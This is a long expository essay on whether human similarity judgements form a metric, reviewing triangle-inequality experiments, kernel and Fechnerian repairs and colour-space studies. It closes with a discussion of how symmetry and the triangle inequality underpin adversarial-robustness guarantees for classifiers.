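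The explanation is plausible, but it can account for almost any violation if researchers choose the weights after seeing the data. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues make this objection to a later model by Nosofsky, which also explains violations by changes in attention, in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (2017). They raise a similar objection to Krumhansl's suggestion that people compare things only on the attributes they have in common. Cuba and Russia would then be close in political system, and Cuba and Jamaica in location, but her theory doesn't specify which attribute people will use.

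There is separate evidence that the basis of comparison changes. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found that people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. In another experiment, the objects on display affected which attributes people treated as important.

Such a cycle is a bigger problem than a failure of the triangle inequality, because it rules out any fixed set of similarities to the target, whether or not they come from a metric. A would have to be more similar to the target than B, B more similar than C, and C more similar than A. An image distance such as LPIPS gives each pair of images one number regardless of what else is on the screen, so it couldn't reproduce such a cycle in triplet judgements.

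### From distances to similarities

Tversky's example about countries remained untested as a numerical claim about similarity until Yearsley and colleagues turned the triangle inequality into a condition on similarities. They assumed Shepard's link function, s = exp(−d), where s is similarity. Because this function turns sums of distances into products of similarities, the triangle inequality becomes

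s(a, c) ≥ s(a, b) · s(b, c).

They call this the multiplicative triangle inequality. Under Shepard's link function, the similarities violate it exactly when the distances violate the original inequality.

To test the triangle inequality, Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each person saw either 19 sets of three countries or 21 sets of three other words. In each set of a, b and c, b was meant to be similar to both a and c, but a and c were not meant to be similar to each other. For example, a razor and a knife are both sharp, and a knife and a fork are both cutlery. People rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 9. The researchers removed people whose ratings varied too much or too little, which left 191 for countries and 197 for the other words. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

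If someone chose all three ratings at random, they would violate the inequality about 25% of the time. Significantly more than 25% of people violated it in 4 of the 19 sets of countries and 10 of the 21 sets of other words. The table gives some of the results.

| a | b | c | People whose ratings violated the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | Knife | Fork | 59.4% |
| Feather | Fur | Bear | 54.3% |
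| India | Pakistan | Iran | 49.7% |
| Fossil | Skeleton | Muscle | 48.7% |
| Ice | Alaska | Hawaii | 46.7% |
| Jamaica | Cuba | Russia | 41.4% |
| Mexico | USA | Canada | 39.3% |
| Australia | UK | Zimbabwe | 7.9% |
| Mule | Negotiator | Counsellor | 7.6% |

Most people's ratings of Tversky's own example satisfied the inequality, although the rate of violations was well above 25%.

Yearsley and colleagues also repeated the analysis without cases in which someone had given the lowest rating to a and b or to b and c. That rating becomes a similarity of zero, which makes a violation impossible. The violation rate expected from random ratings rose to 33%. For countries, 3 of 19 sets were above that rate, which was no longer significantly more than chance would produce (p = 0.067). For the other words, 14 of 21 sets were above it.

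The researchers acknowledge that they chose sets likely to produce violations, so the results do not show how common violations are in general. They mention an earlier study in which at most 0.13% of cases violated the inequality, but that study derived similarities from lists of features instead of direct ratings.

### How a metric can fail this test

The comparison with random ratings is the weakest part of the argument, because someone whose similarities obey the inequality can violate it in more than 25% of their ratings. Suppose a, b and c are on a straight line, with b in the middle. Under Shepard's link function, s(a, c) then equals s(a, b) · s(b, c). Small random errors in the ratings will make s(a, c) less than this product about half of the time, which violates the inequality even though the underlying distances form a metric.

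A rate between 25% and 50% is therefore poor evidence against a metric. In the main analysis, only two sets exceeded 50%, and with 197 participants only the razor, knife and fork set was clearly above it. The lower rates could still reflect some people whose similarities really violate the inequality, but counting violations can't separate them from people who made random errors. Yearsley and colleagues found that some sets consistently produced more violations than others, but this would also happen if some sets were closer to the limit.

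Even a violation rate of 100% would not rule out a metric if the link function were wrong. If three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and similarity is Gaussian, exp(−d²), then neighbouring points have a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.368, and the end points have a similarity of exp(−4), or 0.018. The multiplicative inequality requires the similarity of the end points to be at least 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135, so it fails even though distances on a line form a metric.

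Yearsley and colleagues derive a weaker condition for the Gaussian case:

s(a, c) ≥ s(a, b) · s(b, c) · exp(−2 d(a, b) d(b, c)).

For the three points on the line, the extra factor is exp(−2), or 0.135, which lowers the limit to 0.018, so the condition holds. The researchers still preferred the exponential form, arguing that Gaussian similarity applies to stimuli that people easily confuse even after long training, whereas their words were easy to tell apart. This defence is reasonable for words, but it wouldn't apply to an image and a barely altered copy.

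The way they rescaled the ratings causes a further problem. It turns the lowest rating, 1, into a similarity of zero, which means an infinite distance under Shepard's link function. But someone who gives a pair a 1 may only mean that it is among the least similar pairs in the experiment. Suppose a person rates a and b as 2, b and c as 2, and a and c as 1. All three pairs are very dissimilar, and the ratings seem consistent with a metric. After rescaling, the similarities are 0.125, 0.125 and 0. The product of the first two is 0.016, which is more than the third, so this counts as a violation of the triangle inequality. If the researchers had divided the ratings by 9 instead, the similarities would have been 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, and the inequality would have held.

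This problem affects many possible answers. Three ratings from 1 to 9 can be combined in 729 ways, and 184 of these violate the inequality after rescaling. In 64 of those 184, the pair a and c is rated 1. The second analysis does not solve the problem, because it removed ratings of 1 for the other two pairs but not for a and c.

The researchers' preferred explanation of their results also contains a metric. They favour a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. In its simplest form, each country is a line through a common origin, and the similarity of two countries is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. Suppose Russia's and Jamaica's lines are at right angles, and Cuba's is at 45 degrees to both. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, the similarities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which violate the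 multiplicative inequality. But the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality, so the violation comes entirely from the rule that turns angles into similarities.

The experiment is therefore some evidence against the combination of a metric, Shepard's link function and a linear rating scale, at least for a few sets of words. People compared what they knew about razors and countries, not how anything looked, so it is not direct evidence about perception.

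### One ambiguous face

In a smaller experiment, reported in 2006 in *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements*, Laub, Macke and colleagues tried to produce violations by adding a single ambiguous face to a set of unambiguous ones. They used 20 greyscale pictures of faces. People in earlier studies had consistently identified eight as male and eight as female, and had called three others male about half the time. The last was an average of all the faces in the database. Three observers rated the similarity of all 190 pairs from 1 to 5, four times each, and the researchers analysed each observer's ratings separately.

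For each of the three observers, the researchers selected a group of unambiguous faces whose dissimilarities fitted almost perfectly into a Euclidean space. To check the fit, they converted the dissimilarities into inner products, as Torgerson had done, and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If the dissimilarities are squared Euclidean distances, no eigenvalue is negative, because a negative one would mean that squared lengths along some dimension were negative. When the researchers added one ambiguous face, a clearly negative eigenvalue appeared for every observer.

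Laub and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous face can change how people weigh its features, much as a drawing can look like a young woman or an old one. Suppose an observer sees the ambiguous face as male when comparing it with a man, and as female when comparing it with a woman. The observer might then judge the face to be at distance 1 from each, but the man and the woman to be at distance 4 from each other. This would violate the triangle inequality, since 4 is more than 1 + 1.

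A negative eigenvalue is evidence against a Euclidean space but not against every metric, since some metrics don't fit into a Euclidean space. Laub and colleagues report that, for one observer, adding the face also produced several violations of the triangle inequality. They do not give the size of these violations, which matters because adding a constant to the ratings might remove them. Their calculation also treats dissimilarities as squared distances, which can violate the inequality even when the distances themselves do not.

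The researchers chose each Euclidean group because it fitted well, and left out some of the unambiguous faces. They also do not report the effect of adding one of those instead of an ambiguous face. If an unambiguous face had the same effect, ambiguity would not be the cause. The experiment does show that a set of visual judgements can look almost perfectly Euclidean until someone adds one more picture, so a good fit on a small set is weak evidence that the same distance will work for other pictures.

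### Trees and textures

Triplet judgements can't refute the triangle inequality by themselves, but they can rule out some kinds of metric. Victor and colleagues tested two that arrange stimuli as a tree. In an ultrametric, the stimuli are at the tips of a branching hierarchy, and the distance between two of them depends on how far back their branches meet. This requires

d(x, y) ≤ max[d(x, z), d(y, z)],

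which is stricter than the triangle inequality. In every set of three, the two longest distances must be equal.

An additive tree is less restrictive. The distance between two stimuli is the length of the path between them along the branches, which can have any length. Any four stimuli can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. In an additive tree, the two largest of these three sums must be equal. The four corners of a square fail this test because both diagonals are longer than every side, so the sum of the diagonals is greater than either of the other two sums. Triplet judgements can therefore rule out a tree, since this argument uses only the order of the distances.

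Victor and colleagues applied both tests to their judgements of textures, faces and grey discs. The textures varied in how strongly neighbouring squares matched along rows or along columns. Judgements of the textures did not fit an ultrametric. They fitted an additive tree well when all the textures varied in the same direction, and less well when some varied along rows and others along columns. Judgements of the full set of faces did not fit an ultrametric either, but judgements of the eight faces within each age group fitted one better than chance would predict. Judgements of the discs' brightness fitted an additive tree closely when every disc had the same surround. When some surrounds were black and others white, the fit was worse and varied between observers.

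These results don't count against the triangle inequality. Distances in both kinds of tree are metrics, and so are distances in many arrangements that are not trees, such as points on a flat surface. The results show only that a strict hierarchy models most of these judgements poorly and that an additive tree fits some sets better than others.

The textures are almost enough for the corner test on images. A texture with no correlation in either direction could be y, one with strong correlation along rows could be x, and one with strong correlation along columns could be z. But the set has no texture with moderate correlation in both directions to be w. The judgements that Victor and colleagues collected suggest that x and z would look relatively alike when both correlations are positive. On the map they fitted to the judgements, the two directions are at an angle of 45 degrees or less. The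 coincidence hypothesis predicts the opposite for separable attributes, so people may not perceive the two correlations separately.

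## Can a metric be kept in spite of the violations?

Defenders of metrics can still accommodate Tversky and Gati's corner test by giving up segmental additivity. Jäkel and colleagues give it up by treating similarity as an inner product again.

### Similarity as a kernel

The construction relies on positive definite kernels, a type of similarity function widely used in machine learning. A kernel k gives each pair of stimuli a number k(x, y), which is the same in both directions. It is positive definite if, for any stimuli x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

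Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

This condition holds exactly when each stimulus can be assigned a vector so that k(x, y) is the inner product of the vectors for x and y. If we multiply each vector by its number c and add them all up, the double sum is the squared length of the resulting vector, so it can't be negative.

Some sets of similarities fail the condition. Suppose a and b have a similarity of 0.9, b and c also 0.9, and a and c 0.5, and each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. With the numbers 2, −3 and 2, the double sum is −0.6. Arrows of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so a and c can be at most about 52 degrees apart, and their similarity must be at least 0.62, not 0.5.

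The kernel based on Shepard's law is

k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the two stimuli on attribute i. With p = 1 this is Shepard's law for separable attributes, and with p = 2 it is the Gaussian. It is positive definite for every p above 0 and up to 2, which takes four steps to show:

1. For a single attribute and any number ω, cos(ω(x − y)) = cos ωx cos ωy + sin ωx sin ωy. This is the inner product of the arrows (cos ωx, sin ωx) and (cos ωy, sin ωy), so it is positive definite.
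2. A weighted average of such cosines over many values of ω is also positive definite, as long as no weight is negative.
3. For p above 0 and up to 2, exp(−|x − y|ᵖ) is an average of this kind. The weights follow a normal distribution if p = 2, a Cauchy distribution if p = 1, and related distributions for other values.
4. With several attributes, the kernel is the product of the kernels for each one. The product of two inner products (a · b)(c · d) is the sum of (aᵢcⱼ)(bᵢdⱼ) over all i and j, so it is itself an inner product.

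The third step fails when p is above 2. At x = y, an average of cosines has downward curvature equal to the average of ω², but exp(−|x − y|ᵖ) has zero curvature there. The average of ω² would therefore have to be 0. All the weight would then be on ω = 0, and every pair would have similarity 1.

Because k(x, x) = 1, every arrow has length 1, and the distance between the tips of two arrows is

d′(x, y) = √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

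This metric stays below √2 because k is always above zero, and Jäkel and colleagues find this limit psychologically appealing. The arrow for a stimulus represents its similarity to all other stimuli, and in general the arrows need infinitely many dimensions.

### How the kernel metric passes the corner test

This example uses p = ½ and four drawings like those in the corner test. Drawings x and z are at opposite corners of a square with sides of 2, y is at a third corner, and w is in the centre. Since x and y differ by 2 on one attribute, the sum in the kernel is √2, or 1.414. Their similarity is exp(−1.414) = 0.243, and d′ is √(2 − 0.486) = 1.230. The table compares d′ with the sum alone and with the ordinary Minkowski formula, which raises the sum to the power 1/p.

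| Distance, with p = ½ | x to y | x to w | x to z | Corner inequality | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski formula | 2 | 4 | 8 | fails | fails |
| Sum alone | 1.414 | 2 | 2.828 | fails | holds, with equality |
| Kernel metric d′ | 1.230 | 1.315 | 1.372 | fails | holds |

People's judgements also violate the corner inequality, so a model of them should too. d′ does, because its route through the centre (2.630) is longer than its route around the corner (2.461). The triangle inequality still holds for these points, since the direct distance from x to z is 1.372, well below the length of either route.

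The violation comes from setting p below 1, not from the kernel. The table also shows that all three distances put the pairs in the same order, since each increases with the same sum, and that order alone reveals the violation. With Shepard's own value of p = 1, x is exactly as far from w as from y, and the violation disappears. The sum alone is a metric for any p up to 1, so only the outer power in Minkowski's formula breaks the triangle inequality.

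So the kernel metric can fit Tversky and Gati's results but doesn't predict them. The fit shows that such judgements don't rule out metrics altogether. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to estimate p from some judgements and use it to calculate others. As Hong noted, Shepard's theory can produce a p below 1 if kinds that vary widely on one attribute vary little on the other, but that condition needs separate evidence.

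Keeping the metric this way means that short distances no longer add up to long ones. If three stimuli are at 0, 1 and 2 on one attribute, the distance between neighbours is 1.124, but the distance from the first to the last is only 1.230. The formula also gives implausibly large distances for very small differences. A difference of 0.01 gives a d′ of 0.436, more than a third of the value for a difference 200 times as large. Perceptual noise might smooth this out, as Shepard argued for the exponential gradient, but the formula doesn't include any.

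Asymmetry remains unexplained. The kernel gives the same similarity in both directions, and every stimulus has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the metric can't reproduce the letter or Morse code errors without item biases like those in Holman's model.

### Weights that depend on context

Another way to keep a metric is to let it change. In Nosofsky's 1986 model of categorisation, the distance is

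d(x, y) = (Σᵢ αᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where αᵢ is the attention paid to attribute i in the current context. With p of at least 1, each context has its own metric, as in Shepard's account of shifting attention. A rule that sets the weights from the context, before anyone sees the judgements, would meet Yearsley and colleagues' objection to weights chosen afterwards.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) trains such a rule on people's judgements of photographs. In the original experiment, people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The paper turns each trial into six smaller problems, each made up of the two chosen images and one of the rejected ones. The model has to identify the rejected image as the odd one out.

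The model starts from the numbers that an existing vision network assigns to each image. It calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted lists of numbers for the two images, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the query image. The researchers constrain A_c to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it never gives any list a negative squared length. Each context therefore has its own inner product and its own distance. This distance is a pseudometric, because the weights can ignore some differences completely.

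One example has a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. Without a query, the model groups the cart with the canoe, as vehicles, and leaves out the dog. When the query is a deer, it groups the cart with the dog, because both pictures contain animals, and leaves out the canoe, which is also what people did. Adding context improved accuracy by up to 15% on held-out trials. Accuracy improved with all three vision networks the researchers tried, and with versions of them already adjusted to match human judgements.

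The improvement held on new trials, so it isn't just overfitting. But the comparison may overstate the importance of context, because people had chosen images for their similarity to the query, and the model without context never received the query. A fixed distance could also use the query, by rejecting whichever of the three images is farthest from it. The result therefore doesn't show that the metric itself has to change.

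Born and colleagues mention two further ways their model differs from people. It can reweight any direction in its space, whereas human attention seems restricted to particular attributes. It also treats the comparison as symmetric, and they leave the asymmetries Tversky found in human judgments to future work.

### Models that produce asymmetry

Two other repairs still represent stimuli in a space but don't treat similarity as a function of the distance between two points. In the first, F. Gregory Ashby and Nancy Perrin (1988) represent each stimulus by a distribution of the impressions it makes on different occasions. The similarity of A to B is the share of A's impressions that fall in the region where the observer would respond with B.

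Suppose the impressions of stimulus A along one dimension are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of stimulus B around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. For each impression, the observer names the stimulus more likely to have caused it. The observer mistakes A for B about 11% of the time and B for A 34% of the time, so the confusions are asymmetric. Minimality is also violated, because the observer names A correctly 89% of the time and B only 66% of the time. Unequal noise produces both violations even though the centres of the distributions are points on a line.

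This explanation is easier to test than most, because a researcher can measure the noise in one experiment and use it to predict errors in another. It works best for things that people confuse. Impressions of a panda barely overlap with those of a bus or a teapot, so overlap is a poor guide to which of the two looks more like a panda.

The second repair is the quantum model that Yearsley and colleagues prefer. In its simplest form, where each item is a line, similarity is symmetric. In 2013, Emmanuel Pothos, Jerome Busemeyer and Jennifer Trueblood produced asymmetry by giving more dimensions to items that people know more about. Suppose North Korea is a line and China is a plane. An arrow represents the person's initial state of mind. To compare North Korea with China, the model projects this arrow onto North Korea's line, then projects the result onto China's plane. The similarity is the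 squared length of the final arrow.

The result can depend on the order of the projections. Suppose the line makes an angle of 45 degrees with the plane. Projecting from the line to the plane keeps half the squared length, because the squared cosine of 45 degrees is 0.5. In the other order, the first projection leaves an arrow in the plane that is at least 45 degrees from the line, so the second projection keeps at most half. If the starting arrow is neutral between the two countries, Korea is therefore at least as similar to China as China is to Korea, which agrees with the direction Tversky reported.

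That is a prediction if researchers have measured people's knowledge separately. If they choose the number of dimensions to fit the asymmetry, the model is no more informative than adding a bias for each country. It is also unclear which pictures should get more dimensions, since a viewer usually knows as much about a photograph as about its slightly altered copy.

### Adding up small differences

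A much older approach, which Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860, measures the subjective difference between two stimuli by adding up the just-noticeable differences between them. Suppose people notice an increase in a light's intensity once it reaches 2%. Going from 100 units to 200 then takes about 35 noticeable steps, and so does going from 200 to 400. If every step counts equally, perceived intensity rises with the logarithm of physical intensity.

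*Fechnerian Scaling* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2021) extends this idea to stimuli that don't lie on a line. The method starts with a dissimilarity that need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. It considers every chain of stimuli from a to b, adds up the dissimilarities along each chain, and takes the smallest total, or the limit that the totals approach if there is no smallest. It then does the same from b to a and adds the two results.

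Suppose people's answers give these dissimilarities:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

The direct dissimilarity from a to c is 5, but the chain through b totals only 2. From c to a, the direct dissimilarity is 2.5 and the chain through b totals 3. The final distance between a and c is the sum of the smaller values in each direction, 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. By the same calculation, a and b are 2 apart, and b and c are 3 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, because 4.5 is less than 2 + 3.

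Fechnerian scaling also deals with errors that depend on the order or position of the stimuli. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that two stimuli in a comparison always differ in place or time, or the observer couldn't tell which was which. For example, a line on the left may look slightly longer than an identical line on the right, so its best match on the right is physically longer. The method gives a stimulus and its best match the same label before measuring dissimilarity. It can also subtract the rate of "different" answers to matching pairs. People called two identical Morse signals for B different 16% of the time, so only the part of the rate above 16% would count as dissimilarity from B.

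This relabelling requires matches to be mutual, so if y is the best match for x, x must be the best match for y. Data could show that this is false. The triangle inequality holds whatever the data, because each distance is the smallest total over all chains. In the example, people's answer of 5 for a and c has no effect on the result. Fechnerian scaling therefore defines a metric from judgements instead of testing whether judgements form one. Whether the sum of small steps matches how different two distant things look is a separate, empirical question.

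Under the kernel metric with p below 2, by contrast, a route's total length grows without limit as the route is divided into smaller steps, while the direct distance between its endpoints stays below 1.414.

### Large colour differences

Researchers have used colour to test whether a metric can be kept. Since the nineteenth century, colour scientists have modelled perceived colours as a Riemannian space, in which the size of a small change in colour can depend on the starting colour, and the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them. Distances therefore add up along a shortest path, a property called segmental additivity.

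Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022) report in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* that this additivity fails. People perceived a large difference between two colours as less than the sum of the small differences between them, an effect called diminishing returns. The colour scientist Deane Judd had proposed it decades earlier.

In the experiment, participants recruited online saw three greys in a row and chose whether the left or the right one differed more from the middle one. The researchers used 320 sets of greys and collected 200 to 350 answers for each. They specified the greys on a standard lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), with differences of up to 30 units.

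*Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) explains how such choices can test whether differences add. If they do, telling a difference of 5 from one of 10 should be as easy as telling 25 from 30, since both pairs differ by 5. With diminishing returns, the second choice should be harder. For example, if perceived difference grew with the square root of the actual one, the perceived values would differ by 0.93 in the first pair and only 0.48 in the second.

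The greys might also be unevenly spaced in perception, so the researchers fitted one curve that converts lightness into perceived lightness, and another that converts differences in perceived lightness into perceived differences. In a Riemannian model, only the first curve can bend. The model with both curves predicted people's answers better, and the second curve flattened out as differences grew.

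In *Proximity matters*, a commentary on the study, Brainard (2022) finds the test compelling but raises two caveats. First, Bujack and colleagues assumed that the shortest path between two greys passes only through other greys. If that path passed through faintly coloured shades instead, the row of greys would be a detour, and a shortfall could appear even in a Riemannian space. Second, they combined the answers of many people, each of whom might have followed a Riemannian rule.

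Alternatively, people may judge large differences less consistently. The analysis assumes that the noise in a judgement doesn't depend on the size of the differences. If the noise grows with size, comparing differences of 25 and 30 becomes harder even when perceived differences add up exactly. The two explanations would be hard to separate in these data, because nobody directly compared a large difference with the sum of two small ones.

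Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with a calibrated monitor, which removed the worry about uncontrolled screens. They showed all 320 sets to 34 students and analysed data from 33. A model with evenly spaced greys and additive differences predicted 63.0% of answers. Allowing uneven spacing raised this to 65.1%, and allowing diminishing returns as well raised it to 66.4%. The last improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.061), so the laboratory data alone are modest evidence, but the curve again flattened out. Participants also learned after each trial whether they had chosen the larger difference on the lightness scale. This feedback should have pushed their answers towards that scale, on which differences add.

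In a statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that the old geometry might still be usable with an added function that shortens long distances, although her team could not yet prove this. The kernel formula is a function of this type. If one such function worked everywhere, colour scientists could keep their existing distances and use it to convert them.

A later experiment, reported in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025), counts against such a simple conversion. It repeated the task with 755 people on two lines through colour space, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. Diminishing returns appeared on both, but a curve fitted to answers on one line was worse at predicting answers on the other. This suggests that the correction depends on which colours people compare as well as on how far apart they are. As with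 the greys, the result depends on the lines being shortest paths. The researchers chose them because several earlier measurements agreed there.

Diminishing returns violate segmental additivity but not the triangle inequality, so the colour experiments give some independent evidence about which of the two to reject, a question that Tversky and Gati's test left open. The experiments support the general idea behind Jäkel and colleagues' metric, that large distances level off, but not its particular formula. They also undermine Fechner's assumption that large perceived differences are sums of small ones.

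### Metrics for small differences only

If small differences don't add up to large ones, a metric may still describe the small ones well. Near any particular stimulus, a local metric gives a small change u the size

√(uᵀ M u),

where M is a table of numbers that can vary from one stimulus to another. For a fixed M, this is ordinary Euclidean distance after some stretching and rotation. Changes of equal size form an ellipse around the stimulus, or a higher-dimensional version of one.

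*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) maps such ellipses for colours of equal brightness. Eight people each completed about 6,000 trials in which they picked the odd one out of three rendered objects, two of them the same colour. The researchers modelled each colour as a distribution of noisy impressions, much as Ashby and Perrin had done, and assumed that the noise changes smoothly from one colour to the next. This let them calculate a threshold in any direction around any colour in the plane. They checked the calculations against another 6,000 trials per person that they had not used to fit the model.

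Thresholds were lowest near the grey of the background and rose for stronger colours, and the long axes of the ellipses tended to point towards that grey. One fixed distance on the colour coordinates therefore can't describe even small differences everywhere, although a separate ellipse for each colour can. Hong and colleagues note that thresholds alone cannot show whether the visual system's noise or its response changes across colours. The introduction to *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* starts from the fact that colour still has no generally accepted perceptual metric, although three numbers are enough to specify a colour.

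A photograph takes hundreds of thousands, so nobody can measure thresholds in every direction. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, solved this by letting models choose which directions to test. A model of vision converts an image x into a list of responses f(x). If constant random noise affects these responses, the local metric is

M = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x),

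where ∂f/∂x describes how much each response changes when each pixel changes. This is the model's Fisher information matrix, which measures how well the noisy responses distinguish x from images close to it.

The model predicts that people will notice a distortion most easily along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and least easily along the one with the smallest. The predicted threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. If the two eigenvalues are 400 and 4, for example, people should need ten times as much of the second distortion before they see it.

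Berardino and colleagues computed both distortions for each of several models on six photographs. People saw an original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The researchers adjusted the strength of the distortion to find the threshold at which people were right 75% of the time. A better model should have a larger ratio between people's thresholds for its two distortions.

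Several of the models had been trained to predict human ratings of distorted images, and they performed similarly on ratings not used in training. A four-layer neural network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86. A version of VGG16, a network built to recognise objects, reached 0.84, and a model of early vision with only 12 parameters reached 0.82.

With 19 observers, the small model of early vision predicted thresholds for detecting the distortions much better than both neural networks did. A reduced version of that model also did better than the networks, although its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74. The successful models all included local gain control, which scales each response by the activity around it, as cells in the early visual system do. In a separate comparison with 10 observers, the early layers of the original VGG16 predicted thresholds better than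 its deeper layers did. People could easily see many of the distortions that the deeper layers predicted would be hardest to notice.

This test is much stricter than fitting a distance to judgements people have already made, because each model had to produce two distortions for each photograph, and what people saw could prove it wrong. The test also shows that agreement with ratings is poor evidence that a model has the right local metric, since three models with almost equal scores made different predictions about what people would see.

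*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test can't distinguish two models that share their most and least noticeable distortions, even if their predictions differ for every direction in between. The paper's method instead looks for the distortions on which the predictions of a set of models differ most.

Berardino and colleagues measured only how strong a distortion must be for people to notice it, so their results give little evidence of how bad a distortion looks at five or ten times that strength. If diminishing returns apply to photographs as they seem to for greys, multiplying up from this threshold would overestimate the difference people see.

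## Which parts of adversarial robustness need a metric?

Research on adversarial examples uses distance both to define attacks and to prove that a model withstands them. The definition needs almost none of the metric axioms, but most of the proofs need symmetry and the triangle inequality.

### Defining an attack

The definition of adversarial robustness depends only on which images lie within the budget ε of x, so replacing d with d² changes nothing if we also square ε. To compare budgets, we also need to know which of two altered images is closer to x, and people can tell us this in a triplet judgement.

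Using a single ε for a whole test set requires slightly more, because a change of 0.5 to an image of a panda must count as equal to a change of 0.5 to an image of a bus. It still does not require adding distances or measuring them in both directions.

Some threat models don't use a distance. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) defines an attack as any closed set of pairs (x, x′), which covers attacks that no metric can express, such as erasing pixels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) lets the attacker choose from a set N(x), which can be any non-empty set, and derives the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

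The result of Bhagoji and colleagues depends only on which pictures an attacker can turn into the same image. If a cat picture and a dog picture can both be turned into the same image, any label for that image is wrong for one of the two. Suppose there are ten cats and ten dogs, all equally likely, and we can form at most three such cat-dog pairs without using any picture twice. Each pair forces at least one error, so every classifier fails on at least 3 of the 20 pictures, or 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier does no worse than this.

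### Checking the image that arrives

A classifier in use receives an image z that someone may have altered, and it doesn't have the original x, so it can only check images around z. If the attacker's budget is at most r, then d(x, z) ≤ r, and by symmetry d(z, x) ≤ r. If the classifier also gives the same label to every image w with d(z, w) ≤ r, then x gets the same label as z. The attack has therefore failed if the classifier is right about x.

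This argument fails without symmetry. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that it is easier to remove a signature from a malicious program than to add one signed by Microsoft. Suppose removing a signature counts as a distance of 1, adding one counts as 10, and the attacker can move a distance of at most 1. Let x be a signed malicious program and z the same program without its signature. The attacker can turn x into z, but x is not within 1 of z, because adding the signature back counts as 10. A classifier could label everything within 1 of z as harmless and still label x as malicious, so the check would miss a successful attack.

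If Tversky's contrast model is right, the same could happen with pictures. An added pattern could be within budget when measured from the original picture but over budget when measured from the altered one.

The remedy is to check every image from which the attacker could have made z. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, call the set of these images the inverse set. Their method takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples, any of which may have been altered. It looks for a classifier that gives every image in an example's inverse set the same label, which must be the correct one for training examples. The method works for any threat model, symmetric or not.

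Another option is to make the distance itself symmetric. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) suggests adding the distances in the two directions or taking the larger one. In the example, these put x and z at distance 11 and 10 respectively, so a budget of 1 no longer includes an attack whose original distance was 1. Taking the smaller distance would include the attack but can break the triangle inequality. For example, two programs signed by different companies would each be at distance 1 from the same unsigned program but at distance 11 from each other.

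### Carrying a guarantee to another image

A certified radius is a distance r within which someone has proved that the classifier's label for x cannot change. The triangle inequality lets us carry this guarantee to a neighbour x′. If w is within r − d(x, x′) of x′, then

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, w) ≤ r,

so w has the same label as x. If r is 1 and x′ is 0.2 away, x′ has a certified radius of at least 0.8.

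The inequality also limits how quickly the distance to a class can change. Let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class A, and let a be the member nearest to x′. Then

dist(x, A) ≤ d(x, a) ≤ d(x, x′) + dist(x′, A).

If d is symmetric, we can swap x and x′, so the two class distances differ by at most d(x, x′). The distance to a class is therefore 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the distance between the two inputs.

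*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the triangle inequality to certify classifiers that give an image the label of its nearest prototype, a stored example. Suppose the nearest correct prototype is at distance 0.3 and the nearest wrong one at 1.1. Moving the image by a distance t puts the correct prototype at most 0.3 + t away and any wrong one at least 1.1 − t away. The label therefore can't change while t is below 0.4, half the gap between the two distances. The proof also works for pseudometrics, since it doesn't rely on different images having a distance above zero.

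Neural networks can give similar guarantees. Computing a network's exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks whose outputs are 1-Lipschitz. If the score for one class is 0.8 higher than every other score, no change to the input smaller than 0.4 can alter the label.

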